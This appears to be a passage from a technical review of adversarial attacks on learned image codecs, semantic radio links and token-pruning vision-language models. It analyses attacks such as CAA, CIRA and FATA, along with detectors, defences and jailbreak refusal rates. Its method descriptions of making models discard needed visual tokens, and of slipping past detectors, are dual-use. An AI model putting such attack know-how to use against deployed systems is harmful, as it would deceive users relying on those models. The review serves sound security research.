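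An attacker with this much access could more simply run the public encoder on any photograph of a tiger and send the result, which has natural statistics because it comes from a real photograph. The same substitution works with a JPEG file on an unprotected link, so the main weakness is the lack of authentication, not the use of latents. Xi and Zhu don't measure how much of the original picture their attacks preserve, but the attacks could still be useful for changing one part of a scene and keeping the rest.

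### How much power does a radio attack need?

Someone who can only add a signal to a radio transmission has a harder task. In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of sending an image. The classical system compresses the image with a conventional codec, then protects the bits with a separate error-correcting code. In the semantic system, one neural network turns the M pixel values directly into N analogue symbols, and another turns the received symbols back into pixels. The attacker knows the whole system and the exact received signal, and adds a change s to that signal. They measured robustness as the smallest average power ρ = ‖s‖² that raises the total squared error to a target D.

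For the semantic system, let G be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and let the channel noise have variance σ² per symbol. The noise then moves the output by about G√(Nσ²) at most, and the attack moves it by at most G√ρ. Reaching the target therefore requires

ρ ≥ (√D/G − √(Nσ²))²

This lower bound is meaningless if the expression in brackets is negative, because noise alone might then reach the target. It also leaves out the detail lost in compressing the image into N symbols, and it treats the decoder as linear for small changes.

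For the classical system, Zhang's team considered an attacker who simply adds random noise. This lowers the number of bits the channel can carry reliably. Once that number is too small to describe the image with an error of D, no code can meet the target. The best attack therefore needs at most

ρ ≤ ηNσ² / ((MΘ/D)^(M/N) − 1) − Nσ²

where η is the signal-to-noise ratio without an attack and Θ, the entropy power, measures how hard the images are to compress.

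The semantic system is certain to be more robust where its lower bound exceeds the classical upper bound. Zhang and colleagues say that this covers a broad range of targets, but their formulas support less than that:

- If D is below MΘ/(1 + η)^(N/M), the classical system misses the target even without an attack, so the comparison says little about attacks.
- As D approaches MΘ from below, the classical bound grows without limit, so the condition must fail.
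- If D is above MΘ, they again conclude that the classical system can't meet the target. But such a target is very easy to meet. With Gaussian data, the receiver could do it by always returning the average.

The condition can fail even in the part of the middle range that remains. Suppose each symbol carries one Gaussian number of variance 1, the received signal has nine times the power of the noise, and the semantic decoder divides by 3. To cause a squared error of 0.5 per number, the attacker needs at least 1.3 times the noise power against the semantic system and at most 8 times against the classical one. These ranges overlap, so the theory doesn't show which system is more robust.

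The experiments are better evidence. On small CIFAR-10 images at a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB, an attacker needed a power of 0.11 to lower the PSNR to 15 dB in the semantic system and 0.0075 in the classical one, a ratio of about 14. For data describing the state of a mobile radio channel, the powers at 10 dB were 0.5 and 0.031, a ratio of 16. These are probably powers per symbol. If so, the attack on the semantic image system had about 1.7 times the power of the channel noise, and the attack on the classical one had about an eighth of the noise power.

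The ratios depend on how good each attack is. The classical system used a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, and the attack on it concentrated on bits that the code's structure protects poorly. In one setting, this attack needed a third of the power of one trained by reinforcement learning. A similar improvement in the attack on the neural decoder would narrow the gap.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness to training with channel noise, which they say forces the decoder to be smooth. But, as with the MRI networks, random noise barely tests the decoder's most sensitive direction. A decoder with a gain of 10 in one of 768 directions and 0.1 in the others has the same error under random noise as one with a gain of 0.37 in every direction. An attacker who finds the sensitive direction can move the first decoder's output 27 times as far as the second's with a perturbation of the same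 size.

When LDPC decoding fails, the receiver can tell from the unsatisfied parity checks and request the data again. The semantic decoder, by contrast, always returns a picture. The comparison counts a detected failure as damage, even though the receiver isn't deceived.

Xi and Zhu's results are compatible with these findings because their attacker can rewrite every bit and wants to produce a particular picture, while Zhang's attacker has limited power and wants to cause any large error. To replace a picture over the air, an attacker would have to cancel the original symbols and add new ones. If the two sets of symbols are unrelated and each has a power of 1 per symbol, the change has a power of about 2 per symbol, or 18 times the power it took to ruin the picture. A smooth decoder doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces the whole latent, because it decodes the new latent correctly.

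### Authentication codes need exact bits

The standard protection is a message authentication code. The sender computes a short tag from the message's bits and a secret key, and the receiver, who has the same key, recomputes it. If an attacker changes even one bit, the tags no longer match, and the attacker can't produce a valid tag without the key. Including a message number also lets the receiver detect replays of old messages.

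This works for anything sent as exact bits, including digitised measurements and the latents in Xi and Zhu's tests. It also stops the scaling attack, but not collisions.

A 128-bit tag is negligible for an ordinary photograph, but one of the tokenizers can encode an image as only 32 codebook entries. At 12 bits each, those entries take 384 bits, so the tag would increase the size by a third. The sender could save space by computing one tag for several images.

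Analogue latents are the difficult case because noise changes every value, so the tags would never match. Rounding the values doesn't solve this. With a rounding step of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 8% of the values round to a different integer at the receiver. In a latent of 1,000 values, the chance that all of them round to the same integer is practically zero.

*Privacy-Assured Outsourcing of Compressed Sensing Reconstruction Service in Cloud* (Wang, 2021) describes a similar problem when a cloud server performs sparse recovery for a user. The reconstruction always differs slightly from the original, so an ordinary hash would reject it. Wang proposes an authentication code made from compressed-sensing measurements, meant to tolerate noise but still reveal tampering. But a check that tolerates noise also accepts some deliberate changes of the same size. If the code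 consists of linear measurements and is sent unprotected with the data, an attacker can also multiply both by the same constant, and they will still match. Sending the code over an authenticated digital link would prevent this attack.

*Joint Data Hiding and Partial Encryption of Compressive Sensed Streams* (2025) encrypts some of the measurements and hides them in the low-order bits of others. The values grow from 16 to 32 bits, which adds more data than is saved by leaving the hidden measurements out of the ordinary stream. A 128-bit tag would add only 0.5% to 1,600 measurements of 16 bits, but it wouldn't hide any content. The hiding is also incomplete, because an attacker who used only the unaltered values raised the PSNR by about 16 dB, although this left fewer than 25% of the measurements to work with instead of 40%.

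### A watermark that ruins edited copies

*SLIC* (Huang and Wu, 2024) uses the fragility of learned codecs to protect pictures. The owner adds a watermark to the latent, and the decoded picture looks normal. If somebody pastes part of it into another picture and compresses the result with the same codec, the watermark acts as an adversarial perturbation and ruins the image. Training optimizes for both the normal appearance and the damage after recompression. The watermark makes files about 1 to 2% larger.

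The table shows the PSNR of the Kodak photographs after the second compression. The edits are a light blur, a small rotation with shifting and shrinking, and JPEG at quality 80.

| Codec | No watermark | Watermark | Watermark, then blur | Watermark, then rotation | Watermark, then JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 40.8 dB | 6.4 dB | 7.3 dB | 28.2 dB | 26.1 dB |
| Minnen | 42.1 dB | 6.1 dB | 8.3 dB | 21.2 dB | 28.8 dB |
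| Cheng2020 | 43.2 dB | 5.8 dB | 34.2 dB | 20.9 dB | 6.4 dB |

For each codec, at least one simple edit weakens the watermark considerably. With Cheng2020, a light blur removes most of the damage, although Huang and Wu say that blurred copies still suffer severe damage. They did not test the watermark against a forger who knows the codec and searches for a change that cancels it.

A forger can also save the edited picture in another format, so the scheme works only if people distrust all other formats. Even then, an entirely invented picture contains no watermark and compresses normally.

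The watermark doesn't protect a latent in transit either, because the damage occurs only when the encoder processes a marked picture. In Xi and Zhu's gradient attack, the altered latent goes to the decoder without passing through the encoder again.

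## Does compressing a model's internal representation make it easier to attack?

It can, if the model uses the input to decide which parts of its representation to discard. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often do this to save computation. A small change to a picture can then make them discard the part of the representation needed to answer the question. How often this happens depends on how much an attacker can change the picture and how much of the representation the model keeps. Compression can also weaken attacks that don't account for it.

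### How a model chooses what to keep

A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches, and its vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. The language model processes these tokens together with those of the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model attacked in several of the studies below, uses 576 visual tokens per picture. A 128-frame video can produce over 18,000, according to *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The language model compares every token with every other, so halving the number of tokens cuts this work to about a quarter.

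Many visual tokens are redundant, such as those for a plain blue sky. *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* (2025) lists four ways to reduce them: applying fixed transformations such as pooling; pruning or merging similar tokens; dropping tokens that receive little attention; and using the question to decide which tokens to keep. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) points out that compression inside the vision encoder may discard tokens that the language model needs later.

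Zhang and colleagues study methods that use attention as the importance score. Each token of the question divides its attention among the other tokens, and a visual token's score is the average share it receives from one or more question tokens. The model keeps the highest-scoring visual tokens, up to a set fraction called the retention rate, and discards the rest.

Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the traffic light?" and keeps only the two image tokens with the highest attention scores. The scores are 0.26 for a car, 0.24 for the traffic light, 0.23 for a tree, 0.15 for the road and 0.12 for the sky, so it keeps the car and the light. An attacker then changes the picture slightly, lowering the light's score to 0.23 and raising the tree's to 0.24. Without compression, the light would lose about 4% of its attention and the answer would probably stay the same. With compression, the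 model drops the light, keeps the tree instead, and has to guess the colour.

Linear measurement has no such jump. Let V(x) be the list of tokens for picture x, and let S(x) be the matrix that selects the surviving ones. If the attacker replaces x with x′, the language model's input changes by

S(x′) · (V(x′) − V(x)) + (S(x′) − S(x)) · V(x)

The left term is the change in the content of the surviving tokens, which is small if the perturbation is small. The right term is the change caused by selecting different tokens. It is zero until the ranking flips at the cut-off, then as large as the difference between two whole tokens. In compressed sensing, the matrix A is the same for every signal, so the right term is always zero. An attacker can change the measured values but not which measurements the instrument takes. Rounding in a codec also causes jumps, but a value that crosses a rounding threshold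 moves by only one step.

### Failures that appear only after compression

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to pictures from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The fewer tokens LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL kept, the more accuracy they lost to the noise. The team then made the models keep the same tokens from the noisy pictures that they would have chosen from the clean ones. Accuracy returned almost to its clean level, so the noise did most of its harm by changing which tokens the models kept.

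The compression-aware attack (CAA) alters only the regions that the model ranks as least important. It pushes these regions to the top of the ranking and makes their content less informative. A model that compresses then discards the regions that were originally important. If it kept all its tokens, its later layers could still use those regions, because the attack leaves them unaltered.

The table shows accuracy on POPE with FastV, a method that drops tokens after the second layer of the language model. Without an attack or compression, LLaVA scored 97.8% and Qwen2.5-VL 95.5%.

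| Tokens kept | LLaVA, clean, compressed | LLaVA, attacked, compressed | LLaVA, attacked, all tokens | Qwen, clean, compressed | Qwen, attacked, compressed | Qwen, attacked, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 60.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 37.9% | 81.7% |
| 40% | 94.0% | 56.2% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 29.4% | 85.8% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 47.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% | 22.2% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 6.1% | 87.5% |
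| 10% | 74.0% | 15.9% | 96.5% | 78.5% | 10.8% | 91.1% |

The team's central claim is that models become more vulnerable as they keep fewer tokens. LLaVA fits this claim at every retention rate tested. The attack lowers its performance by 35 percentage points when it keeps 50% of its tokens and by 58 points when it keeps 10%. Qwen follows the same pattern down to 20%, but at 10% the attack does slightly less damage.

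Losing the evidence doesn't fully explain the lowest scores. POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall, so a model that missed every object and always answered "no" would score 50%. Either the sample contained mostly "yes" questions, or the altered regions actively misled the models.

The perturbations were also large, although Zhang and colleagues call them imperceptible. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 grey levels (a budget of 32/255), four times the 8/255 common in attacks on classifiers. If every value in an altered region changed by that much, the PSNR there would be 18 dB.

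### Is compression to blame?

A compressed model may fail under attack because it is vulnerable even without compression. To isolate the effect of compression, Zhang and colleagues compare the share of clean accuracy a model retains under attack with and without it. LLaVA retains 94% of its accuracy without compression and 41% when compressed to 20% of its tokens, a gap of 53 points. The average gap was 48 points for CAA and 2 for random noise. For an ordinary attack designed against the uncompressed model, the gap was usually negative, meaning that compression made the attack less harmful.

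These averages don't show whether the model's answer to the same question changes from right to wrong. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a stricter test. Under this test, a failure is compression-specific only if the model answers correctly on the clean picture with and without compression, and answers correctly on the attacked picture with all tokens but wrongly after compression.

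The team also tested directly whether the choice of tokens causes these failures. They took attacked pictures that failed only after compression and swapped some of the kept tokens for discarded ones, without changing the picture or the number of tokens. Swapping 7.5% of the individually kept tokens corrected 42% of the failures when the team used the known answer to choose the tokens, and 17% when it chose at random. The choice of tokens matters, but the success of random swaps suggests that some of these answers were borderline.

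Restoring a discarded token helped more if the attack had barely changed its content. Li and colleagues used this finding in their attack, CIRA, which reverses the importance ranking across the whole image while preserving the content of the tokens it causes to be discarded. Removing the part that changes the ranking reduced compression-specific failures with one compressor from 18.2% to 3.7%. Removing the part that preserves content raised failures when the model kept all tokens from 6.9% to 23.1%.

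### Attacking an unknown compressor

CIRA's attacker needs access to the vision encoder but doesn't need to know the language model, the question, the compressor or how many tokens the compressor keeps. This is realistic for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a public version of CLIP. Li and colleagues compared CIRA with CAA, VEAttack and CAGE. VEAttack disrupts the encoder's output without accounting for compression. CAGE, also from 2026, targets the tokens most likely to be kept across a range of token budgets, so its attacker doesn't need to know the exact budget.

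The table gives averages over POPE, TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) and MME (general questions), with four compressors that kept between 32 and 192 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

| Attack | Compression-specific failures | Failures with all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CIRA | 20.4% | 6.9% |
| CAGE | 5.9% | 50.2% |
| VEAttack | 5.5% | 46.0% |
| CAA | 3.2% | 3.3% |

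CAGE and VEAttack mostly make the model fail even without compression, so few correct answers remain for compression to change. CAA had very little effect here, even with access to the language model and the question. With FastV keeping 128 tokens (22%), it caused compression-specific failures on only 2.9% of the POPE questions. The main reason is probably that the perturbation budget was an eighth of the one in its original tests. Much of the danger that the January results suggest therefore seems to depend on large perturbations.

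The same CIRA pictures worked with all four compressors. Compression-specific failures rose from 12.0% with 192 tokens to 28.8% with 32. This supports the claim about retention rates, using a much smaller perturbation and a stricter measure. PruMerge, which merges tokens around a few selected ones, was the most vulnerable compressor at 32.0%, so merging doesn't help if the attacker can influence which tokens the others merge into. CIRA also worked on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but the team computed new perturbations for each, so this doesn't show that pictures transfer between models.

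Zhang and colleagues tested transfer to an unknown model. They surrounded each picture with an uninformative border and computed perturbations on a different model, so that the target would keep border tokens instead of the picture's. On POPE, the target lost 53% to 58% of its compressed accuracy when it kept 20% of its tokens after the second layer, compared with a loss of 11% to 19% without compression. However, the border covered about 30% of the patches and its pixels could take any value, making it much more conspicuous than a faint perturbation. Cropping would also remove it.

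The other September paper, *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), introduces an attack called FATA, which also needs only the vision encoder when it targets LLaVA. FATA draws attention away from the most important tokens while preserving their content, with a budget of just 2/255. Several of the authors also worked on CIRA, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

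Under the FATA attack, LLaVA kept 96.3% of its clean accuracy when it used all its tokens. Among the questions it answered correctly with neither attack nor compression, and with each one alone, it got 22.1% wrong when the two were combined. The corresponding rate was 46.4% for Qwen3.5 and 40.4% for InternVL3.5, after the team adapted the attack to them.

Yan and colleagues report a rate of 43.1% for CAGE, compared with 5.9% in the table above, partly because their figure leaves out every question that CAGE had already broken without compression, which was most of them. If about 37% of questions survive the attack without compression and 43% of those fail with it, CAGE causes compression-specific failures on roughly 16% of all questions. The remaining gap between 16% and 5.9% may come from the test conditions. For LLaVA, Yan's team chose the smallest number of tokens that preserved at least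 80% of clean accuracy, and used only questions that the model couldn't answer from a black image.

These conditions also make FATA look more effective than it is. A version that preserves the important tokens' content but doesn't try to mislead the compressor had a failure rate of 14.5%, about two thirds of FATA's rate and almost as high as CAA's 15.7%. With so few tokens left, many answers seem to change after almost any small perturbation. The compressor tests also differ from a system that compresses to save time, because they filled the discarded positions with copies of surviving tokens and so gave the language model a full-length input.

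### Defences and detectors

A defender could remove suspicious regions before the model sees the picture, but it is hard to identify them. Zhang and colleagues tried removing the regions that LLaVA ranked highest, because CAA pushes the regions it alters to the top of that ranking. Accuracy under attack rose from 33.7% to 66.9%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84.1% to 65.5%. Removing the regions that a second model ranked lowest raised accuracy under attack only to 39.8%, about the same as removing regions at random. The attacker did not need to adapt to either defence.

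Li and colleagues had more success with a defence that makes the ranking more stable. It ranks the tokens in the original picture and in three copies shifted by 7 pixels, then keeps the tokens with the best average rank. Important objects usually rank high in all four versions, while tokens that the attack has promoted often don't. With the VisionZip compressor, the defence reduced CIRA's compression-specific failures from 18.2% to 3.4%.

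An adaptive attacker who optimised the perturbation over the same four copies raised the failure rate to 12.7%, about a quarter below the 17.0% that the same attack caused without the defence. The defence also runs the vision encoder on all four copies, which uses up some of the time that compression saves.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors, each set to raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless pictures. Feature squeezing checks whether simple image filters change the model's answers. Mahalanobis-Max measures how far the model's internal features are from those of normal pictures. ML-ATD, the team's own detector, follows activations through the encoder and the language model.

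| Attack | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis-Max | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATA | 2.4% | 13.4% | 49.7% |
| CAA | 2.7% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| CAGE | 14.7% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| FATA without content preservation | 6.4% | 27.8% | 80.1% |

Feature squeezing flagged FATA less often than it flagged harmless pictures. It also compared the model's answers with the correct ones, which a deployed system wouldn't have. ML-ATD did best, but its training attacks came from the version of FATA in the last row, so an unrelated attack might be harder to detect. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors, and an adaptive attacker could probably lower the detection rates further.

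An operator could also rerun a random sample of requests with all tokens. This would expose many compression-specific failures, since the two answers would differ. But compression also changes some answers on clean images, so a disagreement would not prove an attack.

### When discarding tokens helps

Dropping a token also drops any perturbation in it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA under an ordinary attack was 13.1% with all its tokens, 19.6% with FastV and 23.1% with SparseVLM, which prunes in several stages. For Qwen on MME, FastV raised accuracy under attack from 20.5% to 32.7%. These attacks, like those on classifiers with codecs in front of them, did not account for the compression.

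Even CAA can become weaker when the model uses a compressor that CAA wasn't designed for. Yan and colleagues found that CAA reduced LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA to 77.4% with all tokens. When VisPruner, which selects tokens by their importance and variety, kept 192 of them, accuracy under CAA was 83.9%. CAA hides its changes in regions that are unimportant to the language model, and VisPruner may have discarded many of them.

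Discarding tokens may also help against jailbreaks, which are requests designed to make a model break its safety rules. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, suspect that visual tokens unlike anything in the language model's text training disrupt its safety behaviour. They removed the visual tokens that received the least attention from the text. The average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 20.4% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.5% to 24.4% for LLaVA-OneVision.

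Safety again depended heavily on which tokens were removed. Removing those that best matched the text made Qwen much less safe, and FastV cut its refusals on one of the three test sets from 19% to zero. Even with the defence, Qwen failed to refuse about two thirds of the requests. The test sets are also older than the defence, so they don't include an attacker who tries to make the harmful part of a picture resemble text.

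### Networks with compressible weights

A network can also be compact in its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that this makes the network very sensitive to changes in a few directions. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which they call compressible if a few of its parts account for most of its size. In neuron compressibility, the parts are the rows of W. Each row feeds one neuron, so engineers can delete most of the neurons. In spectral compressibility, the parts are the singular values, so a simpler, low-rank matrix can replace W.

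If only a few parts account for most of the matrix's size, those parts must be large. Let W have h rows and h columns, let σ₁ be its largest singular value, and let its k largest singular values make up a fraction c of the sum of all of them. If each of these k values is at least b times σ₁, then

k · b · σ₁ ≤ c · (sum of all singular values) ≤ c · √h · ‖W‖F

where ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Dividing by k · b gives the bound for spectral compressibility:

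σ₁ ≤ (c/b) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖F

The layer can increase a perturbation's l2 norm by at most a factor of σ₁, and the bound on σ₁ grows as k shrinks. A similar bound for neuron compressibility applies to the l∞ norm. For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds and correct for how closely the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers align.

For a matrix with h = 100 and ‖W‖F = 10, the bound is exact when all 100 singular values are 1, since both the bound and σ₁ equal 1. If four singular values are 5 and the rest are 0, the layer can stretch a perturbation five times as much, but the bound rises to 25, which is looser than the elementary bound σ₁ ≤ ‖W‖F = 10. The formula shows the direction of the effect but can badly overstate its size. A higher upper bound also doesn't prove that a network is more sensitive, though the paper includes lower bounds that show the same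 trend.

The team's experiments support the theory. Across several datasets and network designs, attacks did more damage to networks that training had made more compressible. This remained true after adversarial training and when the team reused networks for new tasks. Compressibility also contributed to universal perturbations, which work on many inputs. But the relationship may not be simple. Barsbey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and only excessive sparsity reduced it.

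These results concern networks that become compressible during training. Sensitive directions appear when the remaining parts grow to compensate for the missing ones. Cutting the small singular values out of a finished matrix leaves σ₁ unchanged, so that alone doesn't make the layer stretch perturbations more. Compactness alone doesn't create sensitive directions either, since a measurement matrix with orthonormal rows never lengthens a perturbation, however few rows it has.

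Token selection doesn't enlarge a perturbation as long as the same tokens are kept. It can still fail if the perturbation changes which tokens are kept, because the output then jumps. Smaller weights could make the importance scores change more slowly, so an attacker might need a larger perturbation to reorder them, but the output would still jump once the set changed.
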